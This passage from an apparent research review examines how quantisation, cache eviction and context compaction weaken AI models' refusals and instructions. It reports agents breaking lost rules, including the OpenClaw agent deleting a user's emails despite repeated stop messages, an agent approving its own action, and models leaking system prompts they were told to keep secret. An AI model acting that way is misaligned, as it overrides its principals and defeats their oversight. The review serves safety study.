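Within the GGUF family, refusal changed little until the formats used fewer than 4 bits. AWQ and GPTQ damaged it far more at about the same size as Q4_K_M. Llama 3.2 1B in GPTQ format scored 8 points higher than the original on the main quality measure, but its refusal rate was 68 points lower. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and overturned none of the cases where the model refused less but its quality score didn't show it.

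Kadadekar also found that the internal direction associated with refusal had barely changed in the AWQ and GPTQ models, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97 in every model. Some of these models may therefore still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests without acting on it, although this similarity alone doesn't measure how well they separate individual requests. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was just as true of models that kept refusing.

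*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar split between ability and refusal. Of the models tested, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy best on one set of medical exam questions at 4 bits, but it also had the largest drop in refusal rate on a medical safety test, at 17.8%.

Other studies find much smaller effects. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 520 harmful requests. At 4 bits, refusals fell by 4.7 percentage points when measured by a detector that searches for typical refusal phrases. After they corrected this measurement with human labels, the drop was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. At 8 bits, refusals became slightly more common. They also cite Prasad and Pal, who found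 that standard 4-bit quantisation had little effect on safety in most models and that the randomness setting used to generate text had larger effects.

A model may refuse less often because it has become readier to answer everything, even if it still distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones. Abbas and colleagues therefore also tested 250 safe requests, and found significant changes in four models at 4 bits. The table compares these changes with the same models' refusals of harmful requests (the two columns come from different automatic judges).

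| Model | Change in refusals of harmful requests (points) | Change in refusals of safe requests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | −9.8 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.0 | +22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | −15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | +5.2 |

After compression, SmolLM2-360M refused both harmful and harmless requests less often, so most of its change was a lower overall tendency to refuse. Qwen2.5-0.5B became much worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which would not have been visible in a test with only harmful requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B became better at distinguishing them.

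When the same judge scored responses to harmful and safe requests, refusals across all eight models fell after compression from 59.2% to 55.0% for harmful requests and rose from 18.6% to 19.1% for safe ones. If the two kinds of request were equally common, the information that a model's decision to refuse or answer gives about whether a request is harmful would fall from about 0.13 bits to 0.10, an average loss of about a fifth.

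### Truthfulness, calibration and fairness

There is weaker evidence that compression does special damage to other qualities overseers care about. When Abbas and colleagues scored each answer option separately by its probability, 4-bit quantisation didn't significantly change any model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. When they listed the options under letters, they found significant changes in 10 of 32 comparisons at 4 and 8 bits, largely because quantisation had changed which list position a model tended to choose. On a test of hallucination, one model's accuracy rose by 9.8 points or fell by 13.6, depending on the scoring method.

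Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It affects whether an overseer can tell a checked claim from a guess. Calibration changed in 11 of 80 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about four, and six of those changes were improvements. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) compares models that take up the same total number of bits. In a check on 100 trivia questions, 4-bit models were the most accurate. They were also the most reliable at the lowest of three settings for randomness in the generated text, but at the other two settings 3-bit models did best on one measure of reliability, the Brier score. So for a fixed amount of memory, having more weights at lower precision worked better than having fewer precise ones.

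Results on fairness are mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) finds that quantisation usually improved scores on one English test of stereotypes, although its overall effect on fairness and safety was negative. Nearly every quantisation method made responses to harmful requests less safe in languages other than English, especially Korean. If the sample text used to guide the rounding is mostly English, it will hardly reveal errors in Korean. Abbas and colleagues also cite a finding that better bias scores often come with more refusals to answer, so the scores can be misleading.

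Some of the change in individual answers is close to noise. With one common 8-bit method, Abbas and colleagues found that a model's answer could depend on which other questions were in the same batch. Across six models, rearranging the batch changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantisation did.

### Instructions that disappear from the cache

Cache eviction is closer to the email assistant's problem because it removes parts of a conversation. Eviction methods differ in which tokens they keep. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV keeps those that the last few tokens attend to most.

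In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five such methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They gave each model a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) with a rule not to disclose the instructions, followed by a description of the task. As the researchers deleted more of the cache, the models kept doing the task but increasingly revealed their instructions when asked. With very heavy deletion, the models revealed less, because too little of the text remained to repeat.

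The position of the disclosure rule explains much of this result, although the result also looks like the predicted order, in which side constraints on how to work are lost before the task itself. When Chen, Geh and colleagues put the task first and the rule last, performance on the task deteriorated quickly. The order of loss did not reverse completely, and the extent of the reversal varied with the model and the compression method.

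Suppose a 60-token rule precedes a 240-token task description, and StreamingLLM may keep 100 tokens, including the first four. It keeps 4 tokens of the rule (7%) and 96 of the task (40%). Chen, Geh and colleagues propose a fair version that deletes the same fraction of each instruction, so it keeps 20 tokens of the rule and 80 of the task. They also tried protecting the key words of the rule from deletion. Both changes reduced disclosure with little harm to the task and without enlarging the cache. StreamingLLM benefited most. Deleting equally from both instructions isn't enough if a method keeps the wrong tokens within each one. K-Norm, which chooses tokens by the size of their keys, deleted almost the same fraction of each instruction and still performed badly on both.

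A norm learned in training seems to hold up better under cache eviction. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after about 2,000 tokens of filler, and kept 30% of the cache. A search for typical refusal phrases suggested that refusals had fallen from 98% to 80.5%, but a trained classifier measured 99% before eviction and 99.5% after. Human reviewers agreed with the classifier on 53 of the 56 disputed answers. The model was still refusing, but in less standard words. Its accuracy on mathematics questions stayed at 50%.

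Removing the safety instructions from the prompt made little difference. The classifier recorded 99.5% refusals with the full cache and 97.5% with the reduced one. This fits the prediction that norms in the default policy survive when the context is lost. The protection is incomplete, since the refusal rate recorded by the classifier fell from 97% to 92.5% on another set of harmful requests. The two cache studies also used different models and different kinds of rule, so they aren't a matched test.

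### The compressor's own measure of error

The theories describe an agent that gives up information according to its own objective, but compression methods use other measures. GPTQ, for example, keeps each layer's output close to the original on a sample of text, so an error counts more the more often it shows up in that sample. Suppose one passage in a thousand involves a refusal. Even if the output error is ten times as large on those passages as on the rest, they add only about a tenth as much squared error as the rest do in total. Preserving refusals then barely improves the quantiser's score, however heavily the original training penalised a failure to refuse.

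The clinical study provides some evidence that the choice of sample text matters. Its researchers tried to repair 4-bit models by changing the sample text and, separately, by training them further. In four of five models, both repairs restored accuracy on one medical exam but reduced it further on another.

These experiments support the claim that the measure of error affects what is dropped when the available space stays the same. The cache experiments are the clearest case, because the fair and protected versions kept exactly as many tokens as the originals. The experiments provide much weaker evidence about what a model would drop if it minimised its own loss with less space. Only the toy networks did that, with importances that the researchers had set, and the order in which they dropped information largely matched the theory.

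A shortage of bits is also a poor explanation for the worst losses of refusal. The same six models kept their judged refusal rates within 2.7 points in Q4_K_M format, so about 4 bits per weight was enough for all of them. The damage under AWQ and GPTQ more likely comes from a poor code or from the measure that guided the rounding. To separate these two causes, researchers could quantise one model repeatedly, vary the share of harmful and harmless requests in the sample text, and count how often the model refuses each kind. They would also need a control like the one in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), which compares quantisation with matched perturbations of the model. If random changes of the same size removed as many refusals, the cause would be the fragility of refusal itself, and different sample text might not help much.

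## What do AI agents lose when they summarise their own history?

Cache eviction deletes parts of a conversation by a mechanical rule. In compaction, a language model writes a shorter version of the history, and the agent continues from that.

### How compaction works

Compaction usually has three steps.

1. The software around the model counts the tokens in the history and starts compaction when they reach a set share of the context window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual share at 90–95%.
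2. The software sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the work, with a prompt that asks for a summary.
3. The software discards the old history and starts a fresh context, which contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Anthropic's default summarising prompt asks for anything that would help the model continue the task, such as its current state and next steps. The Pi prompt, which the open-source agent OpenClaw uses, instead has fixed sections, including one for constraints and preferences the user has mentioned. With either prompt, the summary hardly grows with the history. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the history from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, one model's average summary with the Pi prompt grew only from 533 to 631 tokens.

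After the third step, the email assistant depends on the summary as it earlier depended on its notes. It can still search the mailbox and reread its files. But if the manager typed an instruction into the conversation and nobody saved it elsewhere, the assistant will still have it only if the summary includes it.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails. It kept going while she sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, three of them telling it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer it was working on. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident.

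Yue said the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes this explanation to her. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

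The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after new messages told it to stop. When Yue later asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent said that it did and that it had broken the rule. The reply, reported in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, is poor evidence that the rule had survived, because Yue's question repeated it. Accounts of the damage also differ, as the agent's reply mentioned hundreds of emails, while a conference speaker quoted in Fortune (2026) said it had deleted the entire inbox.

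Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with 460 emails and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the agent nearly the same instruction and compacted its history once, at 100,000 tokens. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

The researchers continued each of 20 summaries in five ways, with phrases such as "Keep going," so the 100 sessions weren't fully independent. Five of the 20 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule and in 2 of the 25 with it. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, deletions fell from 30 sessions in 100 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email, so it had also failed to distinguish its principal's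 words from its own.

### How often summaries lose a rule

For a broader measure, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, which are rules about how a task may be done that don't change its goal. They added each rule to the first user message of long tool-use, research and ordinary chat histories. A judge model then checked whether the compacted history still stated the rule. On average, the compacted histories kept 17% of the rules.

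That average covers eight methods, two of which don't write summaries. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens, and neither kept more than 0.4% of the rules in any setting. The average for the six that do write summaries is about 23%. The table shows how much the results varied for two of the models. GPT-5.4-mini's histories were about 220,000 tokens long, and gpt-oss-120b's were about 100,000.

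| Summariser and prompt | Rules kept: tool use | Rules kept: research | Rules kept: chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The same model with the same prompt could keep nearly every rule in one setting and hardly any in another. The chat results may be unusually low because each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations. A summariser might treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer in force, even though the rule began "For the rest of this session".

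A rule's position also affected whether it survived. With the Pi prompt and tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. The lawyer's early request to the email assistant is therefore where rules were least likely to survive. Calling a rule important raised its survival from 24% to 38% when the rule didn't mention how long it applied. This agrees only loosely with the prediction that a higher penalty for missing a rule reduces misses, because a label in the text may affect what the summariser treats as important but doesn't change the objective it was trained on.

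The methods did little better at keeping rules that people had written for their own purposes. None kept more than 28.6% of the 126 such rules taken from GitHub issues.

Salle and colleagues found far less loss in real coding sessions. They extracted 269 user-stated constraints from 44 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code and found 81% of them in the next summary. With a second judge from another model family, the figure was 75.5%. Part of the difference between the studies arises because Salle and colleagues included product specifications, which aren't side constraints. Their judge also counted constraints that the summary clearly implied, while the judge in the other study counted only stated instructions. The studies also used different summarisers, so neither 17% nor 81% is a general rate at which rules survive compaction.

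### Rules about work and descriptions of the product

The coding sessions directly test the prediction that compaction loses rules about how to work before it loses descriptions of the product. Salle and colleagues sorted the constraints by kind. The summaries lost 6.2% of feature requirements (6 of 96), which specify what to build. They lost 35.9% of process instructions (14 of 39), such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which limit what the agent may change. These counts are small, but the second judge also found the lowest loss for feature requirements.

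Salle and colleagues note that an agent can often recover a feature requirement by rereading its own files, while an instruction about how to behave may exist only in the conversation. An ideal summariser with limited space would therefore drop the requirements and keep the instructions. The real summaries kept the requirements and dropped the instructions, which fits the assumption behind the prediction.

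Another possible explanation is that users mention a feature many times in a session but state a working rule only once. Wang and colleagues found that repeating a rule made it more likely to survive, with most of the gain coming in the first ten repetitions. Neither study varied the kind of instruction while keeping the number of mentions the same.

*Lost in Context Compaction* offers weaker early support, because all its rules are side constraints and, in some settings, rules about permitted actions survived no better than rules about process.

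A second experiment by Salle and colleagues used ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction. The table shows what each model's summaries kept across all compactions.

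| Model | Summaries keeping all three rules | Summaries keeping none | Average number of rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 0% | 2.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 25% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1% | 80% | 0.27 |

Compaction affected task performance much less. When the researchers triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000, GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run instead of 2, but its scores on this and another long benchmark stayed about the same. Scores on a third varied too much to tell whether there was an effect. An operator watching only the scores would not have noticed that the rules were disappearing. The stable scores don't prove that the summaries preserved everything about the product, though, because the agent's files held most of its progress.

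### Summaries of summaries

The data-processing inequality does not determine how fast repeated compaction loses rules. In the ProgramBench runs, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 after the first compaction to 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The share of rules still present fell from 69% to 36% to 12%.

If every round had independently kept 69% of the remaining rules, less than 3% would have been left after ten rounds, so later summaries must have copied many of the surviving rules from earlier ones. Part of the rise may come from a change in the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 loses few rules and compacts less often than the GPT models, so the GPT models account for most of the late compactions.

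Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found instead that the first round of summarising lost the fewest decisions. They placed 20 project decisions in a simulated conversation of 88 turns. Each departed from the usual choice, such as a limit of seven retries instead of three. They then summarised the conversation three times, adding more work between rounds. The model retained 91% of the decisions after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. But the total compression also grew, from 9-fold to 17-fold and then 31-fold, so the later losses may come from the greater compression as much as from the repetition.

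### Facts and exceptions

Summaries lose facts as well as instructions. Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then asked the model for 20 of them. It answered eight correctly and said that it no longer had the information for the other twelve.

The 60% loss is probably an underestimate. If the summary contained 40% of the facts, it would have had fewer than four characters for each. In a further test, none of four models recalled more than 5% of the facts after 20-fold compression, which is a more plausible result. At 2-fold compression, recall ranged from 80% for Claude Opus to zero for GPT-5.4, so the choice of summariser matters a great deal when compression is lighter.

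A lost rule is harder to notice than a lost fact, which can be noticed when someone asks for it. Zahn and Chana report that the models kept working with full confidence and returned to ordinary choices, such as retrying three times, without mentioning that anything was missing.

Zahn and Chana also say that compression first discards precise numbers, edge cases and exceptions to general rules. They didn't measure exceptions separately, so that part of the claim is plausible but untested in their work. If the email assistant's summary keeps the ban on discounts but loses the exception that the lawyer granted last week, the assistant will hold drafts that it could send. Losing an exception to a general permission would instead lead it to send drafts that it should hold.

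### What happens when the rule is gone

A rule can fail to guide an agent even while it remains in the context. Wang and colleagues asked a model to choose between an action that followed a rule and one that broke it. In the tool-use setting, the model chose correctly 46% of the time without the rule, 65% with the rule at the start of an uncompacted history, and 98% with the rule just before the question. When the model could act freely with tools, in a test of six of the rules, it followed them 28%, 73% and nearly 100% of the time under the same three conditions. After compaction, it followed them 32% of the time, close to the 28% without the rule, so compaction had removed almost all of the rule's effect.

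Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. In one task, the rule forbade emails to anyone outside the company, and the agent was later asked to send one. A program checked the agent's final action. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke one in 30% of episodes. The experiment had 1,323 episodes, with 189 in each of seven conditions.

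Without any rule, the models took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes. Compaction therefore undid about two-thirds of the rules' effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the forbidden action more often after compaction (59%) than when it had never received a rule (37%). Chen suggests that its summaries made the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule. But each of DeepSeek's two percentages comes from only 27 episodes, so the difference could be due to chance.

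Judges classified 81 of the compacted episodes by whether the summary still contained the rule. The models never broke the rule in the 18 episodes where it did, but broke it in 40% of the other 63. A stronger test with the model GLM-5.1 varied only whether the summary included the rule. The model broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary left it out, and in none when it was added back.

Longer summaries helped, as we would expect from a larger budget. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and the share that the models broke fell from 28% to 7%. Repeated compaction raised violations from zero to 78% over four rounds.

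Where the rule appeared also made a large difference. Compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system message, which many frameworks don't summarise. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the user had stated the rule in the conversation.

These rates apply when someone asks the agent to do exactly what the rule forbids. Chen also set tight word limits for the summaries, so a system that allows longer ones may lose fewer rules.

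### The summariser and the acting model

GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after ordinary compaction in the main test. Chen tested whether this was due to its summaries or its actions by having three models write summaries and giving each summary to all three. The table shows how often the acting model broke a rule, with 15 episodes for each combination of summarising and acting model.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
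|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Every model broke few rules when given a summary by GLM, but GLM itself broke the rule in more than half of the episodes when given a summary by DeepSeek. GLM's good record in the main test therefore came largely from its own summaries.

The table suggests that violations depend on the acting model as well as the summariser, although Chen concludes that they depend only on the summariser. When both models worked from DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, because an acting model that can't recover a missing rule may still be cautious enough to avoid the forbidden action.

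An operator who tests only the acting model will miss most of this. If the email assistant's developer switches to a cheaper model for summaries, the assistant may start sending unapproved drafts even though the model that writes its emails hasn't changed.

### Rules that the model already follows

The theories predicted that norms in an agent's default policy would survive compression better than rules that exist only in its context. Chen's nine tasks can test this prediction. Five had rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit or an approved region for running software. The other four restated norms that models usually learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

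Compaction raised violations by 50 points for the organisation-specific rules and by 6 points for the general norms. Among the general norms, violations rose by 14 points for the rule against deleting data from a production database and by 10 points for the rule against reading a secret access key.

The pattern fits the prediction, but the two groups of rules aren't closely comparable, because the general norms forbid actions that look harmful in themselves, while the organisation-specific rules forbid ordinary ones. The figures also measure behaviour, not what the summaries contained. The summaries may have lost both kinds of rule equally often, with the models' training making up for the missing general norms. If so, a safety test that covers only general norms would show little damage from compaction, even if the agent had lost every rule its operator had added.

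### When a forbidden action is available

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, deliberately removed rules from summaries, so their results measure the effect of a missing rule, not how often compaction loses one. They tested five models in a total of 1,800 runs on simulated workplace tasks, each of which the agent could finish or safely hand back without breaking a rule. In the first 1,200 runs, they varied the urgency of the task, whether the agent could still see the limits on its authority, and whether a forbidden action was available. The table shows how often the agent carried out a forbidden action, with 300 runs in each cell.

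| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules intact | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules removed | 0% | 55% |

The zeros follow from the design, since an agent can't take an action that isn't available. In the second column, removing the rules made violations about six times as common. Urgency had a smaller effect, raising violations from 49% to 61% when the rules were missing and a forbidden action was available.

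Ten further tasks were urgent and gave the agents the option of a forbidden action. The agents broke the rules in 62% of the 250 runs where the rules were left out and in none of the 250 runs where they were included. Ying and colleagues also tested four of these tasks with a summary that kept the rules and found no violations, compared with a rate of 87% on the same tasks when the summary left the rules out. The researchers had picked tasks with high violation rates, so 87% isn't typical, but the comparison shows that shortening the history didn't lead to violations as long as the rules remained.

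In one of those tasks, the agent had to prepare a plan for rolling back a failed software release, without carrying it out, and to wait for the release owner if a check failed. The model hy4-preview asked the owner when the summary included these rules, but changed the live system when the summary gave only the goal, the failed check and the fact that a direct rollback was available. A real summary might not omit the rules while still mentioning the forbidden rollback, as this one did.

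Asking for approval by default can partly make up for a lost rule. In the ten tasks with no rules in the summary, violation rates ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7. In a content-moderation task, hy4-preview asked for approval before suspending five accounts, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash suspended them without asking.

Salle and colleagues found much weaker evidence of the same effect in tasks that weren't designed to give agents an opportunity to break a rule. In 10 of the 12 ProgramBench runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it first did so before any compaction, so lost rules can't explain those first violations. The two GPT models broke a rule in 21 runs. The first violation came before any compaction in only 1 of these, and in 15 it followed a summary that had lost the relevant rule. But these models' summaries lose most rules anyway, so the order of events doesn't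 show that the loss caused the violation.

A more careful comparison includes only runs with no violation before the first compaction. Agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases when the latest summary had lost it and in 0.3% when it had been kept, a difference that could easily be chance. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 lost constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%), which could also be chance. Another 24 lost constraints never came up again.

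These results probably differ from Chen's and Ying's in large part because the agents had different numbers of chances to break a lost rule. The harm from losing a rule depends on the chance that the summary loses it, the chance that the rule matters again, and how much more often the agent then breaks it. To illustrate roughly, suppose that summaries lose 36% of working rules, as in the coding sessions, and that half of these come up again. If losing a rule raises the chance of a violation by 10 percentage points, as the coding sessions suggest, compaction adds about 2 violations for every 100 rules. With the 46-point increase that Ying and colleagues found, it adds about 8. It would add more for an email assistant that negotiates prices every day, because the lawyer's rule would come up in nearly every conversation.

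## Does limited capacity explain these losses?

A summary of a few hundred tokens can't hold everything in a history of a hundred thousand. The simplest explanation for a lost rule is therefore that the summary had no room for it. If so, a larger token budget would preserve the rule.

### Compaction as one rate-distortion problem

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) give the most general form of this explanation in *What to Keep, What to Forget*. They treat cache eviction, prompt shortening, networks with a fixed-size internal state and agents' summaries as one problem. In each, a compaction step compresses the history into a memory Z of at most B bits, and the model must answer a later question Q from Z alone. The best compaction step minimises the distortion, which is the expected error in the answer Y.

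Because the history affects the answer only through Z, the answer can carry at most B bits about what was in the history. Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate:

P(error) ≥ [H(Y|Q) − B − 1] / log₂ |Y|

Here |Y| is the number of possible answers, and H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows the question but not the history. Suppose the email assistant needs a client's reference code, which is equally likely to be any of 1,024 codes, so H(Y|Q) is 10 bits. If the memory keeps 4 bits, the error rate is at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10, or 50%, however capable the model is. The bound can be very loose. A memory with only 16 possible states keeps at most 4 bits, but it can single out at most 16 of the 1,024 codes, so it fails at least 98% of the time.

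For a single yes/no fact, such as whether the lawyer has approved a draft, the formula sets no limit on accuracy. H(Y|Q) is at most 1 bit, so the right-hand side is zero or less even when B is zero. The sharper form of Fano's inequality does limit accuracy on yes/no answers, but one bit of capacity is enough to avoid the error. Limited capacity becomes a serious explanation only when many such facts must share it.

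They compete because the summariser works before anyone has asked the question. Colaco and Lahjouji say that this reduces the useful budget from B to roughly B − H(Q), where H(Q) is the uncertainty about which question will come. Their estimate can understate the penalty considerably. Suppose the assistant has drafts for 16 clients, each equally likely to be approved or awaiting approval, and the manager will ask about one client chosen at random, so H(Q) is 4 bits. If the question were known in advance, 1 bit would be enough, so by their estimate 5 bits should be enough when it isn't. But the summary needs 16 bits to guarantee a correct answer about whichever client the manager chooses. With 5 bits, the rate-distortion formula for yes/no facts gives an error rate of at least 18%.

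### What their experiment measured

Colaco and Lahjouji ran two small tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the first, they hid a value in 2,000 to 8,000 tokens of ordinary text, used one of six methods to delete part of the key-value cache, and asked for the value. With the full cache, the model was always right. With less than about a quarter of the cache left, accuracy was at or near zero for every method.

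The sizes don't fit their explanation of this collapse, which is that the budget fell below the information in the answer, as the bound would predict. A quarter of a 2,000-token history is 500 tokens, and the hidden value takes up only a few. The methods had plenty of space for it, but they selected tokens without information about which ones the question would need. The collapse is therefore evidence for the penalty on compressing too early, or for poor selection, and is only weak evidence about the bound.

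In the second test, the model read a document in pieces, picked up 12 facts, and compacted its memory at intervals. One version replaced its memory with a summary each time. The other kept every piece in an archive and fetched the relevant ones when asked. The archive version recalled about 95% of the facts however often it compacted, while the summarising version recalled between 33% and 56% and did worst when it compacted most often. Colaco and Lahjouji had predicted that errors would grow more than proportionally with the number of compactions, but this result doesn't establish that. The two versions are matched only in how much the model reads at one time, since the archive stores everything.

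Limited space does restrict memory for facts because, as Zahn and Chana point out, a short summary can't hold every exact value. The best evidence that it also restricts memory for rules is that far more rules survived when Chen raised the limit on summaries from 15 words to 300.

### Forty-seven tokens

Chen also tested a fix called constraint pinning. The software copies each rule into a buffer that compaction never changes, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. Production systems compact at 10,000 tokens or more, and the inserted text averages about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of that. With pinning, the seven models broke rules in none of the 189 episodes, compared with 30% after ordinary compaction.

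The 0.5% figure compares the rule with the history, so it understates the share of a summary that the rule would take up. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b's summaries of long tool-use sessions averaged 631 tokens, and a 47-token rule is 7% of that. Under Chen's tightest limit of 15 words, a rule of that length would fit only if the summariser paraphrased it. Pinning also adds the rule's tokens to the summary's existing length. The cache experiments controlled for length, because their repaired versions kept exactly as many tokens as the originals. A matching test of pinning would shorten the rest of the summary by 47 tokens.

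Even so, lack of space is a poor explanation for what ordinary summaries lose. The compactors that Wang and colleagues tested shortened a 100,000-token history 182-fold on average. A 631-token summary fills about half a percent of a 128,000-token window, so the model stopped writing long before it ran out of space. The Pi prompt asks for concise sections, and the models also seem to default to a certain length. In the theories' terms, this resembles a high penalty on information more than a hard limit.

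But a high information price alone wouldn't remove the rules first. In the real coding sessions, the summaries could have included the missing working instructions in place of a few recoverable feature requirements without getting longer. A good encoding of the same length would therefore have kept the rules if it had given them the weight their writers intended. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summariser keeps whatever is needed to continue the task, and that an agent can continue without its rules, though not correctly.

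Two experiments changed the apparent value of the rules without giving the summariser more space. Chen placed a bulky document in the history, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then broke rules in 40% of episodes. When the document also contained a suggestion to drop policy notes to save tokens, the figure rose to 65%. Wang and colleagues raised the rules' apparent value by adding a sentence to the Anthropic prompt that asked for every lasting constraint. On long chat histories, this increased the share of rules kept from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

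Both results suggest that the value placed on the rules affects whether they are kept, but the second also shows that asking for them has a limited effect. The summarisers still lost more than 60% of the rules when explicitly asked for them. GPT-5.3-Codex likewise dropped most of its rules in the ProgramBench runs, although the prompt also included a request for lasting constraints. A prompt can specify what to value, but it doesn't change the weights the model learned in training. The model may also never have noticed the rules it dropped.

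### Rules that get lost in a long history

A language model's attention weights over the tokens in its context add up to one, so a longer history leaves less attention for any one sentence unless the model concentrates on it. A summariser could therefore leave out a rule that it would have kept if it had given the rule more attention.

A result from Wang and colleagues helps to separate limited capacity from other explanations for these losses. They halved the history from 100,000 tokens to 50,000 and left the rule in the first, middle or last user message. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, the summaries stayed about the same length.

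| Position of the rule | Rules kept, 100,000 tokens | Rules kept, 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 36% | 59% |
| Middle | 57% | 70% |
| Last user message | 80% | 81% |

Halving the history halves the material that has to fit in the summary, so if limited space were the problem, rules in all three positions should have benefited. Rules in the last message gained almost nothing. They had less room to improve because 80% of summaries already included them, but they could still have gained in the remaining fifth. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the summarising instruction, which comes at the end. Shortening the history moves an early rule closer to that instruction but leaves a late rule where it was.

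The model that acts can also overlook a rule that is in its context window. In Wang and colleagues' two-option test, a rule at the start of a full, uncompacted history gave gpt-oss-120b some help but barely helped two other models. In a 100,000-token history, it raised correct choices only from 44.5% to 45.7% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 37.9% to 39.3% for Gemma-4-E4B. Both models chose correctly more than 99% of the time when the rule came after a compacted history, just before the question. In Chen's test, which used a much shorter history of 5,900 tokens, GLM-5.1 obeyed a visible rule every time.

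### Information that is present but not usable

Mutual information can't register this kind of failure. It counts what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn, and such an observer would find the rule wherever it was. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that depends on the observer. Let V be the set of prediction rules the observer is able to use. Each rule f takes the evidence x and gives a probability to every possible y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is

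H_V(Y|X) = min E[−log₂ f[x](y)], over all f in V

and the usable information is the amount by which the evidence reduces it:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

where ∅ means that the observer has no evidence. If V contains every possible prediction rule, this is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages may fully determine the enemy's plans, so the mutual information is high, but for a reader who can't break the code the usable information is close to zero. Decoding them creates usable information. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't hold for this quantity.

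Suppose the email assistant initially doesn't need approval, and each of two later messages has an even chance of reversing the current rule. Approval is needed now if exactly one of them reversed it. Together, the messages determine the answer, so they carry 1 bit about it. But an agent that can only weigh each message separately and add up the results does no better than guessing, so it has 0 usable bits. If a more capable model reads both messages and replaces them with "approval needed", the agent gains 1 usable bit. Compaction can therefore give an agent more usable information than the original history did, if the summariser can do the inference.

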